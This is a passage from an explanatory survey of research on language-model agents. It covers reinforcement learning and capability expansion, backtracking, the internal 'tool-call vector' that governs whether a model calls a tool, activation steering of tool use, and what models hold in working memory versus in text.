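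Researchers also test whether the trained model can solve problems that the base model can't. They give both models many attempts at each problem and count it as solvable if any attempt succeeds. A single attempt would be a poor test, because a base model that solves a problem in 2% of attempts will usually fail on the first try but has a 73% chance of succeeding at least once in 64. Du and colleagues took 29 school maths problems that a small model got right only after reinforcement learning. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, so training had made the model more likely to find solutions it could already produce.

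Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) found a clear counterexample in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They invented a programming language for a puzzle about sorting robots by the coloured tapes they carry, so no model could have seen it in pretraining. On one family of these puzzles, a model with 4 billion parameters failed all 128 attempts at every problem. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only perfect programs also failed, because every attempt scored zero and so none had an advantage over the others. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test a program passed, and later switched back to all-or-nothing scores. The model solved less than 1% of the problems for about 450 more steps, and then its success rate rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

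*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) shows how both results can be true. Qu taught three small models two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying F and then G to 12345 gives 23451 and then 53451. The models learned each operation almost perfectly but never solved a test problem that combined them, even in 64 attempts. Reinforcement learning on the combined problems did not improve two of the models. The third improved to 48%, and according to its logs, it had occasionally solved a training problem by luck.

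After 100 demonstrations of combined problems, one of the models that had failed to learn could solve 6% on the first attempt and 18% within 64 attempts. Reinforcement learning then raised these figures to 45% and 48%. The rise from 18% to 48% means the model could now solve problems it had previously missed in all 64 attempts. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) similarly found that reinforcement learning produced new combinations only when the model had already mastered the component skills.

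Qu's experiment also shows that testing for a component skill in isolation can fail to detect it. Some models learned G only inside combined problems. They used it correctly in some full solutions but almost never when asked to perform G alone.

The two sides of the dispute are closer than they seem, because learning when to use a familiar step can make new solutions possible. In the game Countdown, a player must combine given numbers to reach a target. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) reports that base models could write every required pattern of operations, such as A/B+C, but very rarely did so for the puzzles that needed it. After reinforcement learning, a model even used patterns that researchers had kept out of its training puzzles. Learning when to use a familiar step could also require a new internal mechanism, but researchers can't tell by counting solved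 problems whether it does.

### An agent that searches

Very little of this work involves tools. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to search for answers, using 200 questions and a reward for correct answers. They tested it on 100 questions whose second search depends on the result of the first, as in the question about the two Speakers. With 64 attempts per question and up to five searches per attempt, the trained agent solved 81 questions and the base model solved 77. The trained agent solved five questions that the base model did not, and failed one that the base model solved.

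Zhai and colleagues consider this a real expansion of what the agent can do, but the numbers are too small to confirm it. If the two models were equally capable, a split at least as uneven as five to one would happen about 22% of the time. On maths problems, which were not part of the training, the agent gained three and lost three. The comparison with imitation is more convincing. A model that learned to imitate expert searches on the same 200 questions missed nine that the agent solved, and solved only one that the agent missed. The survey *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026) takes the opposite view of reinforcement learning in general and calls the base model's limits "largely unbreached".

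Zhai and colleagues ran an experiment that resembles swapping out ReWOO's Planner or Solver. They took the queries and search results from one model's successful attempt, removed its reasoning, and had either the base model or the trained agent write the answer. Using the trained agent for either the searching or the answering helped by only one or two percentage points, which is within the noise. The agent's reasoning was also harder for the base model to predict than its queries were. Zhai and colleagues take this as a sign that training mainly changed how the agent uses what it finds, but free prose is usually less predictable than a short query. It remains unclear whether training improved the searching, the reading or both, and whether the two depend on different parts of the network.

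### Backtracking without an error detector

Wei and Kim (2026), in *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models*, analyse a model that learns to backtrack without any part that detects errors, although text such as "Wait, that's wrong" seems to imply one. The model moves through a graph in which W branches lead out from a fork. Each branch has K stages, with L parallel edges at each stage, and the target is at the end of one branch. The model is just a table of probabilities for the next move given the last one, and it contains no information about which branch is right.

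Imitating shortest paths never shows the model how to leave a dead end. On the way back, it repeatedly reaches points where one move leads further back and L moves lead forward again. Its expected search time therefore grows in proportion to W × L^K, where W is the number of branches and K is the number of stages. Reinforcement learning also trains the model on its own wrong turns, rewarding it for reaching the target and penalizing long walks. The model learns to keep going back until it reaches the fork, so the expected time grows only in proportion to W × K. With W = 3, K = 3 and L = 5, W × L^K is 375 and W × K is 9.

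A language model is much more complicated than this table and may well detect errors. The proof shows only that efficient backtracking isn't enough evidence that it does.

Other results suggest that written backtracking is partly a habit that models pick up from examples. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, found that reinforcement learning alone mostly produced reasoning that reached an answer without backtracking. They then trained models on artificial example solutions with a fixed number of backtracks before reinforcement learning. On Countdown, a 3-billion-parameter model solved 70% of puzzles when the examples had one backtrack, 39% when they had none and 32% when they had three. The same model did best with five backtracks on Sudoku and with zero on an easier pattern puzzle. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) describes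 backtracking as a useful skill in its search task, but cautions that such names are "anthropomorphized descriptions" and that training determines what counts as a skill.

Backtracking can also happen outside the text a model writes. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studied a model that reasons in its activations instead of in words. On 32% of multiple-choice questions, the model favoured one answer for at least three steps and then settled on another. The abandoned answer was usually the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, and about half of the switches ended at the correct answer. This looks like correction, but a model that simply gathers evidence over time might also change its leading answer.

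### Does the written plan guide the action?

A model can reread a written plan at every later step, which is an advantage over a plan in the activations. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes written steps as external memory. It cites work on "iteration heads", which are attention heads that attend to earlier results in the text, such as "Step 4" when the model is about to write "Step 5". If an agent has written that it needs last year's Speaker, similar heads could bring that name into its next query.

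Venhoff and colleagues provide some causal evidence that the written steps matter, since steering a base model towards the right kind of step made its final answers much more accurate. But the steering also left traces in the activations that the model could use when processing later tokens, so the effect may not have come through the words alone. The content of the words may also matter less than it appears. Cai and colleagues found that training on solutions with wrong answers could still make later reinforcement learning more effective on some tasks. Pan and colleagues cite similar results for prompts, where examples with invalid reasoning can still help a model answer correctly if their structure is coherent.

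A more direct test would be to edit the plan. Suppose the agent writes that it will look up last year's Speaker, and a researcher changes this to the Speaker from two years ago before the agent continues. If the agent then searches for the earlier Speaker, the written plan is a causal variable that people can read and change without examining the model's internals. That would still not identify a planner, because the process that wrote the plan could be spread over many parts of the model. If the agent searches for last year's Speaker anyway, it is following the original question or a plan in its activations, and the written plan is a poor guide to what it will do.

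## The decision to call a tool

An agent can spread a plan over many words, but it commits to a tool call in a single token. In Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, every tool call starts with the same special token, while a direct answer starts with ordinary text. If the model doesn't reason in writing first, its first token shows whether it is calling a tool. Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) traced this choice back through the network in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*

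### Changing one verb

Gong and colleagues' main prompts offer the model one tool, which writes a file, and explain how to call it. The user's message might begin "Save the function body in solve.py" and then describe the function. Qwen3-8B responds by calling the tool, but if the message begins with "Explore" instead of "Save", it answers in text. The researchers used five action verbs, including "write" and "save", and five analysis verbs, including "discuss" and "explore". They built 500 pairs of prompts, estimated the verb's effect on 300 of them and tested the estimate on the other 200.

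An agent's prompt usually has hundreds of tokens, and the tool description, the formatting rules and the task could all affect the decision to call a tool. Gong and colleagues used pairs of prompts that differ only in the verb, so any difference in the activations within a pair must come from the verb. However, they kept only the pairs in which the new verb changed the first token, so the pairs are not a fair sample of requests, and the sharp contrast between the two kinds of prompt partly reflects this selection.

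The effect of a verb also depends on the tool. Requests to "review" the code led to a call 4% of the time with the file-writing tool and 100% of the time with a tool for submitting reviews. For "write", the rates were 100% and 34%, respectively. So the model's choice depends on how well the request fits the available tool, not just on which of two groups the verb belongs to.

### The tool-call vector

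Activation patching showed that the verb has its effect at its own position in the early layers. In later layers, the effect is at the last position in the prompt, where the model computes its first output token. When Gong and colleagues copied the activations at that position in layer 24 of 36 from an action prompt into its matching analysis prompt, the model called the tool on every test pair.

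They then averaged the difference between the two kinds of prompt:

μ = mean over all pairs of [ h(action prompt) − h(analysis prompt) ]

Here h is the residual stream at the last position as it enters layer 24, and μ is the tool-call vector. Adding μ to h on analysis prompts, which tests whether the vector is sufficient for a call, raised the call rate from 0% to 100%. Subtracting μ from h on action prompts, which tests whether the vector is necessary, lowered it from 100% to 0%.

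Gong and colleagues also measured how the vector changed the marker's score, the number the model converts into a probability. The score averaged 32.28 for action prompts and 25.11 for analysis prompts, a gap of 7.17. Adding the vector raised the score by 7.39 (1.03 times the gap), and subtracting it lowered the score by 7.48 (1.04 times the gap).

"Necessary" is slightly too strong for the second result, because subtracting μ moves the activations to about where an analysis prompt would put them rather than simply deleting information. In a more convincing experiment, the researchers ran analysis prompts but replaced the outputs of all MLP blocks in layers 20 to 23 with those from the matching action prompts, which raised the call rate from 3% to 95%. When they then restored the original activations in layer 24 only along the direction of μ, the rate fell to zero. When they restored everything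 except that direction, the rate was 99.5%.

In Qwen3-8B, the vector seems to do more than directly raise the marker's score. It already controls the call at layer 24, but when the researchers convert the activations directly into token scores, a clear preference for the marker first appears at layer 27. Adding the vector also changes how later attention heads behave. The vector's role is less clear in two of the six other models in the study, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, because there the researchers intervened just before the final layer. Near the end of any network, some direction must raise the marker's score, and pushing the activations along it will produce a call without revealing how the model makes the choice.

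### Other tools and longer conversations

Gong and colleagues tested the coding vector on requests to search the web, query a database in SQL and send email. They changed its length for each kind of task but not its direction. Adding it produced a call on all 100 test prompts of each kind, and subtracting it prevented a call on all 100 matching prompts. Random vectors of the same length had no effect. The test prompts still had the same layout as the coding prompts, and each differed from its matching prompt by one verb.

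The researchers ran a harder test on τ²-Bench, a benchmark in which agents talk with simulated customers. They used telecom conversations of 5,385 to 15,690 tokens, with 16 to 43 tools available. Before the model's next turn, they changed its activations but not the text. Removing the vector suppressed 36.7% of the calls the model would have made, compared with 1.5% for a random vector. Adding it induced calls on 70.0% of the turns that would have begun with text, compared with 0.0% for a random vector.

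This is good evidence that the vector doesn't depend on the coding prompts. However, the model still made nearly two-thirds of the calls after the vector was removed. The conversation may have pushed the model so strongly towards a call that a vector of this length couldn't counteract that push, or other signals may have supported the call. The experiment also counted only first tokens, so the induced calls may have used an unsuitable tool or made no sense.

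Some requests, such as questions that begin "Is it true that", imply a need for a tool without asking for any action. On 160 such requests that normally led to a call, removing the vector suppressed 93.1% of the calls. Removing 1.5 times the vector suppressed all of them, while a random vector of that length suppressed 16.2%.

Vectors fitted to the other six models, including Mistral and Granite models, had broadly the same effects, but their strength varied widely. On τ²-Bench, removing the vectors suppressed between 61% and 97% of the models' calls, and adding them induced calls on 7.5% to 92% of text turns.

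### A default that comes from the prompt

Gong and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B tends to call a tool even when the verb is neutral, such as "handle" or "process", so this tendency does not require a verb like "write". To find its source, they removed parts of the prompt. The role instructions introduce the list of tools, the tool description says what the tool does and what inputs it takes, and the format template shows how to write a call. The table gives the average probability that the model's first token opens a call.

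| Parts of the prompt kept | Neutral request | Analysis request |
|---|---|---|
| Role instructions, tool description and format template | 85% | 0.4% |
| Role instructions and format template | 95% | 41% |
| Format template only | 100% | 99.5% |
| Role instructions and tool description | Under 0.001% | Under 0.001% |

The model almost always starts a call when given only the template and almost never does without it. This happens even though the template-only prompt describes no tool and the user may have asked only for a discussion. The measure counts only the marker, so it would miss calls attempted in another format. The tool description makes the model sensitive to the request, though part of this effect comes from the extra text. With unrelated text of the same length in place of the description, the probability of starting a call was 73% for neutral requests and 16% for analysis requests.

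The template belongs to the harness, but it has this effect only because of what the model learned in training, and the effect depends on the request. With the full prompt, Qwen3-8B never opened a tool call when given an empty message, a greeting or an unrelated question. Whether the model calls a tool therefore depends on both the harness text and the weights, and anyone looking for a tool-user in the weights alone would miss the text that sets its default.

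Analysis requests suppress this default. Gong and colleagues used transcoders, the auxiliary networks that also revealed the "rabbit" features in Claude, to divide the MLP outputs in layers 20 to 23 into features. Features more active on analysis requests contributed about twice as much to the tool-call vector as features more active on action requests, mostly by suppressing calls. One of them is associated with words such as "none" and "nothing". Disabling five of the 655,360 features raised the call rate on analysis prompts from 3% to 25.5%, while disabling five random suppressing features left it at 2.5%. The name "tool-call vector" is therefore a little misleading, because much of the vector reflects the absence of signals that suppress a call.

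### One direction, a thousand components

A single direction controls the choice to call a tool, and Gong and colleagues ran two automated searches for a small circuit that computes it. The first search selected 18 components of Qwen3-8B. Copying their outputs from action prompts into analysis prompts restored the full difference in score, but doing the same with random sets of 18 components restored 98% of it. The result therefore doesn't show that the selected components form a compact tool-use circuit. The rest of the network was still running and could pick up the signal from many places.

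Copying the outputs of the 18 components in the other direction, from analysis prompts into action prompts, removed 60% of the difference. A set of 18 components accounted for 98% in a 1.7-billion-parameter model of the same family, but a set of 20 accounted for only 41% in the 14-billion-parameter model. The larger models apparently have more ways to reach the same decision.

The second search was stricter because only selected connections could carry information from the action prompt. With 2,000 connections, the selection included all 18 components but recovered none of the difference. It recovered 28% with 10,000 connections and 81% with 100,000. Those 100,000 connections involved 1,075 components, about 90% of the model's attention heads and MLP blocks. A better search might find a smaller set, but these results don't show a part that could be separated from the rest of the model.

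The tool-call vector is a causal variable with a distributed implementation. It passes the alteration test about as clearly as anything researchers have found in a language model, and it does well on reuse, since the same vector works across tools and in long conversations. The evidence doesn't support calling it a tool-use module, because much of the network helps compute it and the experiments didn't test whether the model's other abilities survive its removal. It also covers only a small part of tool use. An agent has to pick the right tool, fill in the inputs and interpret the result, and Gong and colleagues studied none of these.

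Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing selective removal in *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering*. They asked five models to begin each step with a heading such as "Reasoning", "Code" or "Search", and computed vectors that push a model away from a tool's heading. On maths problems, steering with these vectors cut Llama-3.1-8B's average number of tool calls from 1.93 to 0.35, while its accuracy fell only from 51% to 48%. Its accuracy fell further, from 56% to 45%, on questions that needed up-to-date information, which would make sense if the model was missing searches it needed. Results varied between models, and Mistral-Small's accuracy on the maths problems fell by more than ten percentage points.

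### Whether to call and which tool

If agents had a general tool-user inside them, different tools should share some machinery. Chen and colleagues compared their vectors for running code, searching and asking the user a question, and found cosine similarities from 0.32 to 0.64. These values are not strong evidence of overlap, because each vector was made by subtracting the activations for a tool's heading from those for the "Reasoning" heading. That method would produce similarities of about 0.5 even if the activations for all the headings were unrelated and equally large. The dimensions with the largest values also mostly differed between vectors, and Chen and colleagues concluded that the tools have largely distinct internal signatures.

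This seems to conflict with Gong and colleagues' finding that one vector works for files, web searches, databases and email. The output formats may explain the difference. Qwen3-8B writes the same marker before any tool's name, so it can decide whether to call a tool before deciding which one. In Chen and colleagues' format, the heading names the tool, so the model has to decide both at once. If this is right, the output format set by the harness helps determine whether "call a tool" exists as a separate variable.

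Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, studied only the choice between tools. They averaged a model's activations over two or three requests for each tool, then added the difference between two tools' averages to the activations for a new request. In eight models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, this switched the call to the intended tool in 56% to 78% of cases. For example, a request for the weather in Tokyo became a web search for "weather in Tokyo".

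To test whether their vectors only raise the score of a tool's name, Wu and colleagues also compared each one with a vector built from the output weights for the names. In the last layer, the output vector worked at least as well. In the middle layers of the three models they examined closely, the tool vectors switched more calls than the output vectors did, and they kept most of their effect after the researchers removed the part that points towards the names. The tool vectors therefore capture some of the choice before the model turns it into a word.

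The control is coarse, however. It never switched a call between "send_email" and "send_message", whose vectors are nearly parallel. On a list of real tools grouped by subject, it usually led to a tool from the right subject, but to the right tool only about a third of the time. Reading the choice from the activations is also easier than it looks, because a separate text model given only the user's request could identify the tool about as well. When Wu and colleagues patched individual components, they found a few attention heads and layers that carry the preference between tools, but no complete circuit.

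### Other signals before a call

Two further studies looked for signals just before a model decides whether to call a tool. *To Call or Not to Call* (Shi, Peng et al., 2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features much as transcoders break down MLP outputs. In six models, five or fewer features usually predicted, almost as well as the full activations did, whether the model would call a tool or ask the user for missing information.

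Their main finding concerns what happens when the evidence is balanced. They subtracted the average activity of the features for not calling from that of the features for calling, which gives a margin m, and fitted this equation to the models' choices:

P(call) = σ(βm + β₀)

The function σ converts any number into a probability, and σ(0) is 0.5. If only the balance of features mattered, β₀ would be zero and a model with m = 0 would call a tool half the time. But β₀ was positive in all six models, and Qwen3.5-4B had an 89% chance of calling a tool at m = 0. The size of this offset depends on how the margin is defined, because equal activity may not mean equally strong evidence. The offset remained in 34 of 36 versions of the analysis with different layers and autoencoders.

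Shi and colleagues pushed the activations against the offset. Qwen3.5-9B then correctly avoided calling a tool more often, with the rate rising from 38% to 55% of cases, but its accuracy on requests that needed a tool fell from 96% to 92%. The method did not help the two Gemma models overall. The offset was also detectable in the base model of Qwen3.5-4B, so later training can't be its only source.

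Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, trained probes to predict whether the next step of a task required a tool, according to the dataset's reference answer. The probes were right 75.3% of the time for GPT-OSS-20B and 71.4% for Gemma 3 27B. The most useful features were mostly in late layers. Disabling ten of them changed the GPT-OSS probe's prediction in 4 of 10 test cases. This tested only the probe, because the researchers did not run the model with its own activations changed.

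The results suggest that the probe detects a need for a tool more than an intention to use one. In a set of test conversations, GPT-OSS failed to make 34.2% of the calls it needed, and the probe flagged about 75% of those failures. In the main test, it flagged 74% of the steps that needed a tool. If the probe were detecting the model's upcoming decision, it should have flagged far fewer of the steps where the model skipped the call.

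Both studies agree with Gong and colleagues that information relevant to the decision is present before the model writes anything. Shi and colleagues also found the same default towards calling, which other signals have to overcome. They attribute it to a bias inside the model, but they did not vary the format template, so part of their offset may come from the prompt. Tatsat and Shater's results show how much the default can vary with the setting. GPT-OSS made unnecessary calls on 7.7% of the steps that needed no tool in one dataset, but on 56.3% of such steps in another dataset with different tools and a different format.

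"Call or don't call" may also be too simple a description of the choice. *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (Li and Li, 2026) distinguishes four options: calling a tool, asking for missing information, answering directly and declining. Li and Li trained a classifier to spot likely mistakes in the small model Phi-3.5-mini, and whenever it flagged one, they pushed the model's activations towards the right option. Of 200 mistakes treated this way, 107 became correct and 46 turned into a different mistake. The classifier also flagged 93 correct decisions, and the push made 52 of them wrong.

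Pushing activations in the chosen direction worked better than pushing them in random ones for five of the seven models Li and Li tested, all but Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. In Mistral-7B, the chosen direction corrected 12 more decisions than it spoiled, while random directions corrected an average of 29 more than they spoiled. Li and Li could also read a decision accurately at layers where changing the activations had little effect on it. Chen and colleagues found a similar gap in Llama-3.1-70B. A probe could distinguish the "Code" and "Reasoning" headings almost perfectly, but pushing along the probe's direction left about five times as many tool calls as pushing along the simple difference of averages.

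## Working memory: what models hold internally and what they hold in text

To answer the question about the two Speakers, an agent has to keep the first Speaker's name available while it searches for the second. In CoALA, a data structure in the harness holds the name. In a model trained end to end, the name stays in the context. Researchers often call the context the model's working memory, although psychologists use that term for something else.

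### What psychologists mean by working memory

Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch developed the best-known theory of working memory in 1974, after asking what short-term memory is for. *The multicomponent model of working memory fifty years on* (Hitch, Allen and Baddeley, 2024) describes their experiments, in which people had to remember irrelevant items while they reasoned, read or learned words. Remembering a few items made little difference. Remembering as many as they could hold made people worse at all three tasks, but they could still do them. Baddeley and Hitch concluded that the short-term store is only part of a larger system, which also has a "central executive" that directs attention. The model has separate stores for speech and for visual and spatial information, because a task can disrupt one without disrupting the other. For example, keeping a stylus on a moving spot of light disrupted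 a spatial memory task but not a verbal one.

Hitch and colleagues compare these components to continents, which are worth distinguishing even though their exact boundaries are uncertain. They also mention the criticism that "central executive" is little more than a label for a homunculus, a small person in the head who does the real thinking. So even in people, which of these labels name real parts is still partly an open question.

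*Working Memory in the Prefrontal Cortex* distinguishes short-term memory, which only stores information, from working memory, which also manipulates it. *Information maintenance in working memory* quotes a definition by the neuroscientist Bradley Postle, which covers only information that "is not present in the environment".

A context window has few of these features. Its limit is thousands of tokens or more, whereas people can hold only a few items. The text persists without rehearsal, and the network that reads it does any manipulation. By Postle's definition, the context is more like a notepad, and working memory would have to be information the model holds without writing it down.

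### Numbers that never appear in the text

In the N-back task, a standard test of human working memory, people see letters one at a time and report whether each matches the letter N positions earlier. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* that this tests something different in a language model, because the model can look back at the earlier letters. They therefore tested 17 models on values that never appeared in the context.

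In the first test, the user asks the model to think of a number from 1 to 10 without revealing it. A scripted reply confirms that it has done so, and the user asks whether the number is 1, or 2, and so on, with a fresh conversation for each question. If the model has chosen a number and answers honestly, its rates of "yes" must add up to 1:

Σ_{i=1}^{10} P(yes | "Is it i?") = 1

For instance, a model that chose 7 in 60% of conversations and 3 in the rest would answer yes 60% of the time when asked about 7 and 40% of the time when asked about 3. These rates sum to 100%. For 11 of the 17 models, the sum was close to zero because they nearly always answered no.

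The other main test is a magic trick. The user asks the model to think of four numbers, then to duplicate, rearrange and discard them over several turns, setting one aside along the way. The last number left always equals the one set aside. The table shows results for some of the models.

| Model | Sum of "yes" rates (should be 1) | Trick solved when answering directly | Trick solved with written reasoning |
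|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 1.09 | 2% | 21% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 1.20 | 26% | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0 | 1% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0 | 3% | 32% |
| o4-mini | 0.03 | not tested | 36% |
| o3-mini | 0.21 | not tested | 97% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.64 | not tested | 100% |

A sum near 1 doesn't prove that a model has chosen a number, since a model that answered yes at random a tenth of the time would also score about 1. GPT-4o's sum rose to 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3 and fell to 0.08 when it was 1 to 20, so its good score for 1 to 10 was probably a coincidence.

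Reasoning models do much better on the trick, but they don't need to remember anything from the start of the conversation to do so. The trick works for any four numbers, so a model can invent them when asked the final question and work through the steps in its reasoning. Huang and colleagues likewise attribute the success to the reasoning text, which serves as a scratchpad.

Their third test is harder to interpret. The model pretends to have an object in mind and answers up to 250 questions comparing it with others, such as whether the object is heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 86.5% of games, after about 75 questions on average. But when the researchers told it the object at every step and gave it the correct rankings, it still contradicted itself in 72.5% of games, so forgetting the object can't explain most of these failures.

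### Why a newer model doesn't solve this

These models are old, but newer standard language models have the same problem with secret numbers. As Shkolnikov (2026) explains in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, a standard language model's internal state depends entirely on its weights and the tokens it has processed. Chance enters only when the model picks the next token. A model that has replied "DONE" to the same request to choose a number is therefore in the same state every time, so it can't have chosen 3 in one conversation and 8 in another.

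Shkolnikov tested this with two newer models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. When the prompt only told the models to choose secretly, their later answers were spread over all ten options, but when the prompt stated the secret choice, they gave that option about 99.9% of the probability.

*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) proves that an agent that sees only the public conversation can't reliably host a game of Hangman. Suppose the board shows "_AT" and the player guesses C. If the secret word is CAT, the agent must fill in the letter, and if it is HAT, the agent must reject the guess. The conversation so far is the same in both cases, so the agent gives each reply with the same probability in both and can't always be right.

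The proof applies only to secrets that vary from game to game. A model that always derived the same word from the opening message could play consistently, but anyone who had played before would know the word.

In practice, models don't do even this. Baldelli and colleagues had four open models host 50 games of Hangman each. After four turns, they copied the conversation, asked for the secret word in one copy, and asked in each of the others whether a particular candidate was the word. A model passed if it confirmed only the word it had revealed. The models passed in 2% to 12% of games when the harness discarded their reasoning after each turn, as chat interfaces commonly do, and in 82% to 98% when it kept the reasoning. When the harness instead had them update short private notes every turn, they passed in 76% to 100% of games, and the notes took up about a tenth as much space as the reasoning.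 Baldelli and colleagues also document failures in the commercial apps for GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

For secrets like these, the memory is the transcript, including any part hidden from the user. Whether an agent has such a memory depends on what its harness keeps.

Models also hold some information they haven't written. A transformer can use the activations it computed at earlier positions as well as the words. In Gemma-3-27B, the coming rhyme is available at the line break, several words before the model writes it. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) found that the answer a model favoured settled before any answer appeared in its text, even when the answer was wrong. Such internal values can persist and affect what the model does, but they can't vary independently of the text that produced them.

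### Finding the right letter and misreading it

*Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Dongyu Gong, 2026) investigates why models do badly at N-back even though they can look back at every letter. The study covers 15 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 families, with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. Each test sequence had 24 letters, and the prompt contained three solved examples and the correct answers for all earlier letters.

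Gong measured performance with d′, the distance between a model's responses to matches and to non-matches in units of their spread, which is zero for guessing. The median fell from 2.57 for 1-back to 0.91 for 4-back and 0.52 for 6-back. As in people, most errors involved lures, letters that match at the wrong position. In the sequence R, T, K, R, the last R is a lure in 2-back because it matches the letter three positions back. In 2-back, the models mistook 79% of lures one position away from the target for matches, compared with 4% of other non-matches.

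This has two possible explanations. The model's attention may be too imprecise to separate the target position from its neighbours, so the model attends to the wrong letter. Or the model may attend to the right letter, while information about other letters interferes with its output.

To distinguish them, Gong used activation patching to find the attention heads that matter most for the task, then checked where those heads attended when the model missed a true match. They attended to the wrong place in only 7% to 16% of misses. In the rest, either the heads' output already pointed to the wrong answer, or it pointed to the right one and later layers lost that information.

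On lures, the heads usually attended to the wrong position, because they match the current letter wherever it occurs. To reject a lure, the model has to combine the letter with its position. A linear probe on the model's activations distinguished lures from true matches almost perfectly, and in 2-back it correctly identified 95% of the lures that the model had mistaken for matches. The model's answers barely distinguished lures from matches. As with the decodable rhymes in Qwen and Llama, the information was present in the model but had little effect on its answers.

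Gong then changed the activations to see what would improve performance:

| Change | Median effect on d′ |
|---|---|
| Replace the ten most important heads' outputs with their averages | −0.93 |
| Do the same to ten random heads | 0.00 |
| Sharpen the attention of the top three heads | +0.05 |
| Halve the information about which letter each non-target item is | +0.60 |
| Remove a random set of directions of the same size | −0.03 |
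| Remove the target's letter | −1.54 |

Reducing the information about the other letters helped in 42 of 43 combinations of model and N. Qwen2.5-14B's d′ on 3-back rose from 1.60 to 3.38, above its normal score on 2-back.

A simple formula from the paper shows why this might help so much. Let S be the strength of the true signal, β the average push from the other letters, σ_D² the variation they add, σ_z² the remaining noise, and α the share of their information that the researcher removes:

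d′ = (S + (1 − α)β) / √((1 − α)²σ_D² + σ_z²)

If S is 2, β is −0.5, σ_D² is 1 and σ_z² is 0.25, d′ is about 1.3 with nothing removed and about 2.5 with half removed, because the other letters then mislead the model less and add less noise. The formula is only a rough guide, since it predicts that removing everything works best, but in the real models removing half worked better.

This is strong evidence against blurred attention as the main cause, but weaker evidence for the exact alternative. The researcher has to know which letter is the target to spare it, so the change also does part of the model's task by marking the right position. A more direct test would be to strengthen the position information that the probe found and see whether the model then rejects the lures.

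If Gong is right, "working memory" in these models refers to a process of reading from the text, limited by competition between items rather than by a store filling up. *Unable to Forget* (2025) explains similar behaviour differently. It found that models with 0.6 billion to over 600 billion parameters retrieve information less accurately as interference from other information increases, and it attributes this to a limited representational capacity like that of human working memory. The decline alone can't distinguish a full store from competition between items, but Gong's experiments favour competition.

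Some theories of human working memory also explain errors by competition between items at the moment of use, but the models, unlike people, don't have to keep the letters in mind. The limit is also not built into transformers. When Gong trained small two-layer networks on N-back from scratch, their performance depended on how they encoded each letter's position. Networks that learned their own position codes had a d′ of 6.4 to 7.2 at every N, and two other common codes gave 4.5 to 5.9. Networks with no position code, or with one that only favours nearby letters, had a d′ of only 1.3 to 1.8 at every N.

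This process would be hard to remove from a large model. Disabling the ten most important heads lowered d′ by about 1.6 in the smallest Pythia models but by only 0.21 in Qwen2.5-14B, which suggests that larger models spread the process over more heads.

### Keeping track of changes

An agent often has to update what it knows, whereas the letters in an N-back sequence stay the same. Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *WMIP*, gave 18 models short stories about scores. In one, Leo starts with 15 points, receives 2 from Carol, then loses 2 and then 3, ending with 12. The models were right 31.7% of the time with three to seven updates and almost no room to write, and 88.0% of the time when they could write out their steps.

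Newer models vary widely on this test. GPT-5.2, with its reasoning switched off, answered 56 of the 60 questions correctly without written steps, so it could evidently do several updates internally. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered none correctly, but the test allowed only one number and 16 tokens, and the model often ran out of space. With 50 or more updates, no model got more than 10% right. The whole story stayed in the prompt, so the models had difficulty with the calculation.

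Written steps help partly because the model can reread them, but there is evidence that it also tracks the state of a problem internally as it writes. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025), reviewed by Pan and colleagues, found neurons in later layers that correspond to the possible states of a problem. As the model writes each step, a circuit updates which state is active. The circuit works even when some written steps are noisy or missing, so it does more than copy the last line. Pan and colleagues also review work that found neurons in Llama-2 that hold partial results, such as the digit carried in a sum.

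*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) separates rereading from calculation in an agent that moves files, some of them locked. The agent occasionally receives a message that a file's lock has changed, without its new state. It has to work out the new state from the history, which always stays in the prompt.

When Qwen3-8B acted without reasoning, 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file involved a locked one. When it reasoned before each action, the rate was about 2%, whether or not the harness kept the reasoning from earlier turns. In episodes twice as long, keeping the earlier reasoning lowered the rate from 4.6% to 1.7%.

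Outdated notes can also cause errors. In 75 cases, Qwen3-8B had correctly noted that a file was unlocked before a later message announced that it was now locked. Without fresh reasoning, the model moved the locked file in 31 cases when its notes were still in the prompt and in 10 when they weren't. With both the notes and fresh reasoning, it moved the file in 21.

Mouseli and Moayedi then replaced the agent's reasoning with reasoning written for a history in which one lock was different. The agent acted on the replacement even though its own history contradicted it. This test is similar to editing an agent's written plan, and it shows that the state written in the reasoning causally affects what the agent does. Replacing the reasoning with dots or with an accurate table of the locks didn't give the same benefit, so the agent needed more than time to compute or a correct record.

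When asked about the locks without being allowed to reason, the agent gave answers that depended on different parts of the prompt than its actions did. This is hard to explain if both rely on a single internal record. The agent's most useful memory seems to be the conclusion it has just written.

### Training a workspace

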